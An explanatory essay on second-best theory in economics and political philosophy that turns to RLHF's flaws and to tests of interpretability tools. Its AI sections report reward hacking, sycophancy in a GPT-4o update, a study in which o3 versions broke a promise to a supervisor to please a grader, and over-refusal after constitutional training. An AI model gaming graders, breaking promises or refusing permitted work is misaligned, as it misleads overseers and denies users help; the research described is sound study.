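Lipsey and Lancaster proved that the conditions for an ideal economy do not guarantee an improvement when a government applies them one at a time. They did not prove that partial reform usually fails. Lipsey's *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017) claims that, without more knowledge of the case, satisfying one of these conditions is just as likely to lower welfare as to raise it, but the theorem does not establish those odds.

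In the cement company example, the tax's effect on welfare depends on the pollution damage per tonne. The table gives welfare for three levels of damage, with the tax set equal to the damage each time.

| Policy | Damage of 10 | Damage of 30 | Damage of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both faults | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Competition only | 2,400 | 800 | −1,600 |
| Pollution tax only | 1,837.5 | 937.5 | 150 |
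| Competition and tax | 2,450 | 1,250 | 200 |

Competition alone brings most of the possible gain when the pollution is mild, and the tax alone does when it is severe. The two fixes would both make things worse if made alone only when the damage is between 20 and about 53 dollars a tonne.

The size of the harm also varies. In Lipsey's three-good example, abolishing a 4.8% tax on Z makes people worse off by the equivalent of about 0.02% of their consumption. A government might reasonably accept that risk to get a simpler tax system. The example suggests that the largest faults are the safest to repair, since abolishing a 30% tax on Z would have raised welfare.

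Piecemeal repair is safe when the flaws do not interact, which economists express as a condition called separability. In the algebra, suppose that changing the amount of good $i$ or good $j$ has no effect on the value or cost of an extra unit of good 1 or good $n$. Then $H_i$ and $H_j$ are both zero, and the ordinary rule between the two goods survives:

$$\frac{F_i}{F_j} = \frac{\Phi_i}{\Phi_j}$$

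If the polluter in the cement example were a brickworks in a competitive market, and the monopolist were a distant publisher with different customers, the two flaws would be separable. A government could tax the brickworks and break up the publisher in either order. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, describes separability as very restrictive in an economy with thousands of products, many of which are substitutes or share inputs. But Laroque and Gauthier, in *Separability and Public Finance*, set out several situations in which the best policy in an imperfect economy follows the ideal rules. Exact separability is probably rare, but flaws often interact only weakly, and when they do, a sensible repair will seldom do much damage.

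### Ng and Lipsey on acting under ignorance

Governments rarely know how strongly one market affects another. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best* (1977) that this ignorance is a reason to follow the ideal rules. He considered a policymaker in "informational poverty", who suspects that flaws elsewhere have moved the best level of some tax away from its ideal level but has no idea in which direction. He assumed that the harm grows faster the further the tax is from its best level.

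Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm is the square of the distance between the tax and its best level. In an ideal economy the best level would be zero, but because of flaws elsewhere it is either 5 or −5 (a subsidy), with equal probability. A tax of zero does 25 units of harm in either case. Raising it to 1 does 16 units if the best level is 5 and 36 if it is −5, an average of 26. A policymaker who cannot tell which way to move should therefore keep the tax at zero, the best level for an ideal economy. Ng's argument has had some influence on policy. Lipsey lists a 2008 report by Australia's Productivity Commission among the works that cite it in support of first-best rules.

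Lipsey objected that no real policymaker starts from the ideal level. Suppose the tax is already 10, and the policymaker can't tell whether the best level is higher or lower. The same arithmetic now favours leaving it at 10. Lipsey therefore thought Ng had found an argument for the status quo. In *Theory of Third Best* (2017), Ng replied that economics would be no use for public policy if governments should maintain whatever situation they are in. Lipsey answered that he meant this advice only for cases where governments know nothing about which way to move.

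Lipsey and Ng ended their exchange with a joint piece, *Concluding Comments to the Debate*. They agreed that both theories are formally correct, but still disagreed about whether Ng's rule applies when a government is not already following the ideal policy.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the policymaker doesn't know. If the best tax is equally likely to be 5 or −5, cutting the tax from 10 to zero reduces the average harm from 125 to 25. If it is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the same cut raises the average harm from 25 to 125. Ng therefore needs some reason to think flaws elsewhere push the best tax above its ideal level about as often as below it, while Lipsey needs some reason to think the current tax is about right, for example because officials have adjusted it over the years in response to its effects. Neither belief follows from ignorance alone. Lipsey also has a more practical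 reason for leaving things alone, since research and enforcement cost money that governments can spend on problems they understand better.

They also argued about a factory that emits smoke. Ng thought Lipsey would have to leave it untaxed until somebody had worked out all the effects on the rest of the economy. Lipsey said he would tax it too, because everyone knows the smoke does harm, so this is not a case of ignorance. That reason seems insufficient, because everyone also knows the pollution in the cement example does harm, and taxing it still makes society worse off. A policymaker needs to know how the tax will affect welfare as a whole, including the effect of any cement that people have to do without.

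Lipsey also doubted that the harm from a bad tax keeps growing faster as the tax rises. Once a tax is high enough to end all sales of a good, raising it further changes nothing. The harm must therefore level off eventually, and in that range a small change in a random direction does good on average. But in Lipsey's example the harm starts to level off only when the tax passes 106%, a rate he admitted has little practical relevance. He left open whether this would happen sooner in an economy with many more goods.

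### Wagner's objection

Richard Wagner, another economist, wanted to drop the theory altogether. In *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, he wrote that it amounts to "filling imaginary economic boxes". He thought the theory belonged to one particular model and might be useful for blackboard demonstrations, but could not help with public issues, where people have to rely on plausible reasoning instead of proofs. Davis and Whinston had already complained in *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best* (1967) that economists were working out second-best policies for an imaginary policymaker who knows everything, and ignoring the difficulties of carrying those policies out.

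Wagner is right that nobody can calculate the second-best policy for a whole economy. Lipsey agrees, and says he would never have given policy advice if he had thought it required such a calculation. He and Lancaster meant the theorem only as a warning against using the ideal conditions as a guide to piecemeal reform. The warning is useful because it prompts people to look for other flaws that a reform might aggravate. Fowlie and colleagues did this for the cement industry, and had to estimate the size of the interactions. Robin Boadway's *Second‐Best Theory* (2017) describes how this kind of analysis became part of cost–benefit analysis, the standard method for evaluating public projects.

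For everyday policy, Lipsey recommends narrower aims than the welfare of the whole community. Officials can ask where to build a bridge so that it relieves the most congestion, or which policy achieves a given cut in pollution at the lowest cost. These questions are easier because they leave out most of the economy, but for the same reason they can miss losses elsewhere. An official who cares only about pollution would call the cement tax a success, since it reduces the damage from 1,200 to 750. But buyers, the company and the treasury together lose 712.5, more than the 450 the neighbours gain. Lipsey wants officials to look for side effects like this one and try to reduce them. This is sensible, but it requires much of the wider comparison that the narrow aim was supposed to avoid.

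### Does comparing real options require an ideal?

Economists can draw the ideal cement industry on a graph, but people arguing about a just society have no equivalent, and philosophers disagree about whether they need one. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls began with the principles of a perfectly just society and left most questions about unjust ones for later. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that this is the wrong place to start.

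Sen held that we can compare two real options without knowing what perfect justice is. A review in La Vie des idées quotes his comparison with mountains, in which knowing that Everest is the highest does not help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is taller than McKinley. Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* adds that Sen accepts incomplete rankings. People can agree that one arrangement is worse than another without being able to rank every possibility, and Sen wants them to remove injustices they can recognise.

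Sen also argued that knowing the ideal is not enough. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red. In a similar example from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce may prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford matches the ideal on two counts out of three.

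The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks these examples depend on describing the options by the wrong features. Nobody values silver paint the way people value freedom. If we describe societies only by things that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, perhaps the best attainable society is the one closest to the ideal. But this does not make the ideal a useful guide. Suppose one society has more freedom but less security than another. To say which is closer to the ideal, we need to know how much freedom is worth how much security, and once we know that, we can compare the two societies directly.

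The reviewer in La Vie des idées objects that the mountain comparison is too easy, because everyone agrees to measure mountains by height, whereas people who disagree about justice often disagree about what to measure. That is true, but it shows only that we need a standard. In Lipsey and Lancaster's notation, the standard is the function $F$, and the ideal is the point where $F$ is highest. We can use the welfare formula for cement to rank 1,200 above 937.5 without knowing that the maximum is 1,250. Imagining an ideal society may help people work out what they value, but thinking about real cases can also do this.

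A. John Simmons defended Rawls in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) by looking at reforms over time. A change that makes society a little more just now may lead away from the most just society we could eventually reach, for example by using up the support that a larger reform would need. Simmons argued that we therefore have to know what society we are aiming for before we can choose among reforms. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, raises a harder case, in which reaching a more just society would mean sacrificing one generation for later ones.

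The cement example supports part of Simmons's argument. Suppose the figures are yearly, and the government can tax the pollution now but needs five years to break up the monopoly. Taxing at once costs 262.5 a year for five years, or about 1,310. The complete reform then gains only 50 a year, so it takes another 26 years to make up the loss. The government would do better to wait and introduce both measures together. It might still accept the early loss if this were its only chance to pass the tax. That decision depends on whether the break-up will really follow, so a government that compares only today's options cannot make it well.

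But the government needs to know that some better state is within reach and how likely the tax is to lead there, rather than what a perfect economy would look like. Simmons seems right that we should consider where each reform leads when choosing between them, but that destination can be a realistic one.

### Gaus on searching a rugged landscape

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus pictured possible societies as a landscape, with similar societies close together and more just ones higher up. If the landscape is a single smooth hill, Sen's method is enough. People can compare their society with its neighbours, move to a better one and repeat until they reach the top. If the landscape is rugged, they may get stuck on a minor peak, where every small change makes things worse even though a higher peak lies further away.

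Landscapes become rugged when the features of a society interact, and such interactions are also why piecemeal repair can fail. The earlier table works as a small landscape if each step changes one policy. With damage of 30 a tonne, leaving both faults alone is a local peak, because either repair on its own makes things worse. With damage of 10, every step is an improvement if the government starts with competition, and with damage of 60, if it starts with the tax. So even where partial reform works, a government can make things worse by choosing the wrong repair first.

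Gaus thought that ruggedness gives ideals a role but also makes them unreliable. Our experience helps us judge societies much like our own fairly well, but we know far less about very different ones, and an ideal society is usually very different. When the way to it leads downhill, people have to give up a fairly certain improvement nearby for a distant peak that may be lower than it looked. Gaus's title refers to the tyranny of always choosing the distant peak.

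The nearby gain is not always the right choice. In the cement example, a government that understood both faults could go straight from 1,200 to 1,250 by repairing them together, and it should not reject that plan just because each repair fails on its own. But the case for a temporary sacrifice gets weaker as the destination gets less familiar and as more later steps have to succeed.

### Wiens on moral and political principles

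Many political theorists accepted that Lipsey and Lancaster's warning applies to institutions but thought it didn't apply to basic principles. On this view, a poor country may need different institutions from a rich one, but both should aim for the same balance of freedom, equality and security. Wiens argues that the theorem can apply to the balance itself. Its mathematics covers any attempt to maximise something under constraints, and some philosophers choose principles in roughly this way, by weighing several values and asking which possible society does best overall.

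Wiens describes a society by how much freedom, equality and security it has. The ideal society has a certain level of each and a certain balance between each pair, such as the ratio of freedom to security. Wiens concludes that if circumstances prevent one of these ideal balances, we should not necessarily aim for the others, even if we could achieve them.

The conclusion follows from the general theorem, but Wiens's numerical illustration of it doesn't work. With $f$, $e$ and $s$ standing for freedom, equality and security, the ideal balances in the model are $f/s = 2se^2$ and $f/e = 2es^2$. Both simplify to $f = 2e^2s^2$, so they are the same condition. Breaking one therefore breaks the other, whereas the theorem is about conditions that we could still satisfy when another is broken, but shouldn't.

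Suppose the value of a society is $f \times e \times s$, where $f$, $e$ and $s$ are its levels of freedom, equality and security, and the three levels can add up to no more than 3. The ideal society has a level of 1 for each, which gives a value of 1. Now suppose freedom has to be twice as high as equality. If we still keep freedom and security equal, as they are in the ideal, the best we can do is 1.2 for both and 0.6 for equality, which gives a value of 0.864. But freedom at 1.33, equality at 0.67 and security at 1 gives 0.889. Equality now rises with freedom, so an increase in freedom is worth more than before, and keeping freedom and security equal leaves freedom too low.

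Wiens also shows that some constraints do not have this effect. Suppose instead that equality cannot rise above 0.8. The best choice is then to divide the remaining 2.2 equally, so that freedom and security are both 1.1. This keeps the ideal balance between them and gives a value of 0.968. Wiens is right that political theorists often go too far by treating any departure from ideal circumstances as a reason to distrust all the ideal principles.

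No one can measure freedom precisely, and Wiens doesn't suggest trying, but the distinction still helps us judge a partial reform. If the remaining flaw will stay the same whatever else we change, the usual rules for everything else still hold, but they may not if it responds to the reform. The cement company responded to the pollution tax by cutting an output that was already too low. If a quota had fixed its output at 40 tonnes, the tax would have raised money for the government and done no harm.

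## Training models on human feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This makes it fluent but not very helpful. In an example from *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025), the model might continue the request "Can you help me understand this contract?" with "Or are you too busy now?"

By 2023 the usual remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Zhang criticised for depending on its raters' opinions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it for their chatbots. RLHF has serious flaws, but so do the methods the companies could have used instead.

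### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each prompt.

OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters (the numbers it learns). For each pair of answers, $y_w$ is the one the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other. If the rater ranked $K$ answers, training minimises

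$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer it 73% of the time. If the rater does prefer it, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If the rater prefers the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted probability of that choice.

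In the last step, the language model answers new prompts and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the new model gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the earlier model, which had only imitated the contractors, gives the same answer. The second term penalizes the new model for drifting from the earlier one. Without this penalty, models often learn to write nonsense that happens to score well, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

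The penalty also limits how much good the training can do. The best possible model under this objective satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier model flatters the user in 5% of its answers and the reward model scores flattering answers one point too high. With $\beta = 1$, the share of flattering answers rises to 13%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 28%, and with $\beta = 0.25$ to 74%. A good behavior that also started at 5% and deserved an extra point would increase by the same amounts, and a developer has to choose $\beta$ without knowing which of the reward model's scores are mistaken.

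In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained this way, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time on tasks such as summarising a text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked the new models about as much as those who had. The models showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

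### Raters who err and disagree

Casper and colleagues sorted RLHF's problems into those that better methods could fix and "fundamental" ones that need something besides RLHF. One fundamental problem is that people can be fooled. In an early experiment, a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because the raters could not tell this from grasping. In another study, people who checked summaries for errors missed more than half of the critical ones, even with unlimited time.

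The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and standard RLHF treats their disagreements as noise. Comparisons also record which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. In a hypothetical example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of answer is always worth 1 to raters, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. The second kind is worth 4 on average, but it loses 60% of the comparisons.

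Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that no voting rule can solve the problem of disagreement. The argument rests on a theorem by Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose case for public research funding Demsetz attacked. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. These preferences over three answers come from one of Mishra's examples:

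| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 45% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Most raters prefer answer A to answer B (55%), B to C (75%) and C to A (70%). A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent this cycle. If it is trained on every pair equally often, it will rank B first, because B wins the most comparisons overall. If the raters had never seen C, it would have ranked A above B. RLHF here violates one of Arrow's conditions, that a third option should not change the ranking of the other two.

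Mishra concludes that RLHF cannot align a model with everybody at once, and recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups. Publishing the rules seems sensible. Arrow's theorem applies equally to a committee voting on a list of principles, so it gives no reason to prefer the committee to RLHF. Casper and colleagues point out that democracies also fail to satisfy everyone, yet people tend to find them more acceptable than less democratic systems.

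### Models that learn to please the grader

Even when raters agree, a model can earn a high score by behaving in ways the developer didn't want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

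A model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour is harder to detect than one that flatters, since it acts just like a model that pursues what its developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

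In the test that followed, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had said that it rewarded honesty. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same trend appeared in minor coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences affected the model's behavior more as training went on, while the balance between users and leadership changed much less.

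This evidence comes from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues warn that other runs could differ. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the grader in the invented documents was an automatic program that scores code. The result therefore counts against reinforcement learning in general at least as much as against human feedback, and it suggests that replacing the raters with a program would not remove the problem. It also makes the usual safety tests less informative, because a model that tries to please graders is likely to do well on them.

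### Why nobody can write a perfect specification

One response to all these failures is that developers should specify more carefully what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why this has limits. It compares a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions, to a contract. A complete contract would specify what happens in every possible situation, and people can hardly ever write one. For example, a farmer's promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't settle what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

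People who design rewards can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they do think of takes time and money. They also can't express some of what they want in a form that current methods can learn. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system circled, hitting targets, without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A perfect specification is therefore not a realistic alternative.

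Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply the missing terms, and the two authors want AI systems that can draw on human norms in a similar way. They also note that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. A developer who releases a model and plans to correct its rewards later makes the same choice. Whether that is wise depends, as with early driverless cars, on how much harm the model does before the correction.

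Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish unavoidable gaps in a reward from plain drafting errors. The GPT-4o update looks more like an error, because a better version was available and OpenAI went back to it.

### What developers could have used instead

The cheapest alternative was to leave GPT-3 as it was and write better prompts. Two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would make GPT-3 more helpful. The winning text did improve its answers, but raters still preferred the full-size InstructGPT 71% of the time, compared with 85% when GPT-3 had no such help. Prompting involves no further training, so the model has no new reward to game. It still repeats falsehoods from the internet, however, and whoever writes the prompt decides whose preferences count. (The team picked the winning text by its score from a reward model, so even this option relied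 partly on human rankings.)

Developers can also filter harmful documents out of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this led to less harmful output and slightly worse language modelling. They also warn that efforts to reduce toxic language can make models worse at handling text from under-represented groups. Somebody has to decide which documents are harmful, so filtering is also subject to human errors and disagreements, and one version of the method uses a reward model to do the filtering. Developers could instead stop after the first step of RLHF and train only on good sample answers, but raters preferred InstructGPT to a model trained that way about 73% of the time.

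Anthropic's constitutional AI replaces human judgements about harmfulness with those of a model that follows written principles. As Pattison describes it, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers in the light of a principle, and is then trained by reinforcement learning on AI feedback. Anthropic found that this made its models significantly less harmful on standard tests. It is cheaper than hiring raters, and outsiders can read the principles, though Anthropic chose the first 16 in what it called an ad hoc manner. But people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 46% of cases in one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, and in up to 10% in another. The developer also needs a way to know that the AI judge is aligned. A model can exploit this judge too. Pattison reports that too much training of this kind leaves models refusing to answer at all, since a refusal is almost never harmful.

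OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about the company's written safety rules before it answers. A second model, which is given the rules, judges the results. Written rules are easier to inspect than thousands of rankings, but training still rewards the model for satisfying a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that this type of training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

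Researchers have also proposed debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the objection that debate, like RLHF, rewards whatever people find most convincing, whether or not it is true.

A company could also have spared the public all these flaws by releasing nothing, but OpenAI already had customers for GPT-3 before it had InstructGPT. If it had rejected RLHF, it would probably have kept selling a model that made things up more often.

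For an ordinary chatbot in 2022, then, RLHF seems to have been better than its realistic alternatives. But most of the evidence consists of raters' preferences, which are what RLHF trains a model to satisfy. The fall in made-up information is more convincing, because raters could check a summary against the original text. None of these comparisons show that RLHF is safe enough for systems whose work people cannot check. Casper and colleagues recommend combining it with safety measures that fail in different ways, but they admit that such measures may be hard to find, because other methods share many of RLHF's problems.

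### Did research on RLHF help?

A company choosing a training method can take the available methods as given, but the researchers who developed RLHF also affected which methods became available. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 to make AI safer, and he defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice. He also thought the research had done little to speed up the industry, because training on sample dialogues worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He did not claim that all RLHF research is good for safety.

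In one critic's view, work meant to make models safer had mainly made them easier to sell. The critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which by one estimate reached 100 million monthly users within two months. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

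They disagreed less about the size of the effect. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money sped up AI development perhaps three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment, which would raise the estimate to three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

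Much of the remaining disagreement was about what would have happened without this work on RLHF. Christiano compared the actual outcome with a world in which OpenAI trained much the same chatbot on sample dialogues, or another team developed RLHF a little later. The critic compared it with a world in which chatbots stayed too unruly to sell and investors held back.

The critic's main evidence was Sydney, the aggressive chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney had apparently been trained with the next best method after RLHF, and the critic called the result "economically unviable". But this account of its training was an outsider's guess. Microsoft also chose to release Sydney, so a world without RLHF might have had worse chatbots as well as less investment. The InstructGPT results fall between the two positions. Raters judged training on sample answers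 clearly worse than RLHF but better than prompting.

Another commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing. He answered, correctly, that doing something sooner or differently still matters, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. His defence works best if the safety benefits were harder to replace than the commercial ones, for example because safety researchers learned things from having early access to RLHF that they could not otherwise have learned in time. The comments contain little evidence on this.

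Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would at best create an "overhang", a stock of unused capability that somebody could exploit later. One reader asked whether it would be better if everyone then agreed not to rush. This adds another baseline, which is realistic only if enough companies would keep to the agreement.

### Is alignment already non-ideal theory?

Pattison sees RLHF as a practical vindication of Sen's disputed view that people can compare real options without an ideal. Raters say which of two answers is better without describing a perfect one. Developers fix failures as they appear, and most of their rules forbid particular harms. Pattison calls this approach non-ideal theory and argues that its success shows AI development can be guided without an ideal of justice, though such an ideal may sometimes help.

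This description is fair, but Pattison's definition is easy to satisfy. It includes any attempt to act justly that does not begin by working out a perfect ideal, which would cover most of what governments and companies do.

Pattison also argues that RLHF is much less exposed to the problem of the second best than older work on fairness in machine learning. Some researchers in that field reasoned that race would not matter in a just world, so they removed it from the data. Other details, such as postcodes, then stood in for race, and developers found it harder to detect discrimination. RLHF avoids that mistake because its raters start from no such ideal. But Lipsey and Lancaster's warning applies to any partial improvement, whether or not the person making it has an ideal in mind. Adding users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward was a reasonable change, but it did harm because of how it interacted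 with the rest of the reward.

There is also reason to doubt the claim of success. Pattison bases it on the steady improvement of language models, especially at refusing to produce toxic text. But Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may behave well only where it expects a grader to reward it, so the improvement may not extend to other situations. Comparisons also cover only the answers a model produces. Casper and colleagues warn that once those answers stop varying, further feedback may not correct the reward model's mistakes, which would leave the model stuck on one of Gaus's minor peaks.

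Pattison accepts that ideals may become more useful when AI systems plan for the long term, pursue positive goals or face deep moral conflicts. A model that advises on pensions for people not yet born needs some way to weigh their interests. But that is a standard for comparing policies, which Sen's approach also needs, rather than a description of a perfect society.

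## Interpretability tools tested against simpler methods

A model's answers may not show whether it is only trying to please its grader. Interpretability researchers instead study a network's internal activity to work out what it computes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared judging a model by its behaviour to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. He wanted a test more like a medical scan, which would be very likely to reveal deception, power-seeking and other faults. By 2027, Anthropic aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

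Some people doubted the tools would ever be worth the effort. An earlier essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that whatever you want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". In 2025, three groups of researchers compared one popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, with simpler methods, and it usually performed worse.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

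As a language model reads a text, each layer of the network turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of a few thousand numbers, its activations. Write $h$ for one such list. A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on these lists. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record $h$ for each, and look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

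$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

high for the harmful ones and low for the rest. As in the reward model, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. A probe costs almost nothing to run because the model computes $h$ anyway, but somebody has to know what to look for and supply the labels.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They are a response to the fact that most single neurons in a language model seem to react to a jumble of unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites $h$ as a mixture of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature will match one concept. It computes the features $f$ and then uses them to rebuild the original activations:

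$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $g$ sets weak signals to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, and $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. (Some versions penalise the total strength of the features instead.) The penalty $\lambda$ is the amount by which a feature must reduce the error to stay active. If $\lambda$ is 2, a feature that reduces the error by 3 stays active and one that reduces it by 1 does not, even if the second is the one a safety researcher cares about.

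One commonly used autoencoder has about 131,000 features, with around 114 active at a time. Another AI model usually labels the features by reading texts that activate them. Researchers can steer the original model by adding a feature's direction to $h$. Amodei describes how Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

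Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an autoencoder's features against. Researchers therefore mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the model's activations and how few features they used, which are the two things that training optimises.

### 113 tests against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders have a practical benefit. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and ran the texts through Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on 16 or 128 autoencoder features and compared them with five ordinary methods that use the model's activations directly.

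Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a researcher would do better with autoencoder probes among the available methods. They simulated a researcher who tries several methods on each task, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and only then uses it on new data, so that the final results can't influence the choice. Given plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes would have slightly lowered average performance.

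The team expected autoencoders to help more when data was poor, since a short list of meaningful features should make a probe less likely to learn nonsense. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions.

Autoencoder probes also tended to do worse when new texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. When the team translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64, so the feature was mostly detecting the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

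Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoders on one dataset, using features from the whole text instead of only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. The autoencoders' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too, so much of the apparent benefit had come from limiting the ordinary probes to the last token. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, promising results repeatedly disappeared when the team worked hard enough on the simpler method.

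The team also admits that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only a little. Doing worse than an ordinary probe is therefore weak evidence that the features are wrong, but good evidence that they aren't very useful for this task.

### AxBench: finding concepts and steering with them

Probing only requires a tool to recognise a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether tools could put a concept into a model's answers. Its 500 concepts came from published lists of autoencoder features, and a language model wrote examples of each. In the detection test, methods had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. In the steering test, methods had to make Gemma models include the concept in answers to unrelated requests.

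An AI judge gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets zero. The table gives averages over the models and layers the team tested.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
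| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of further training) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

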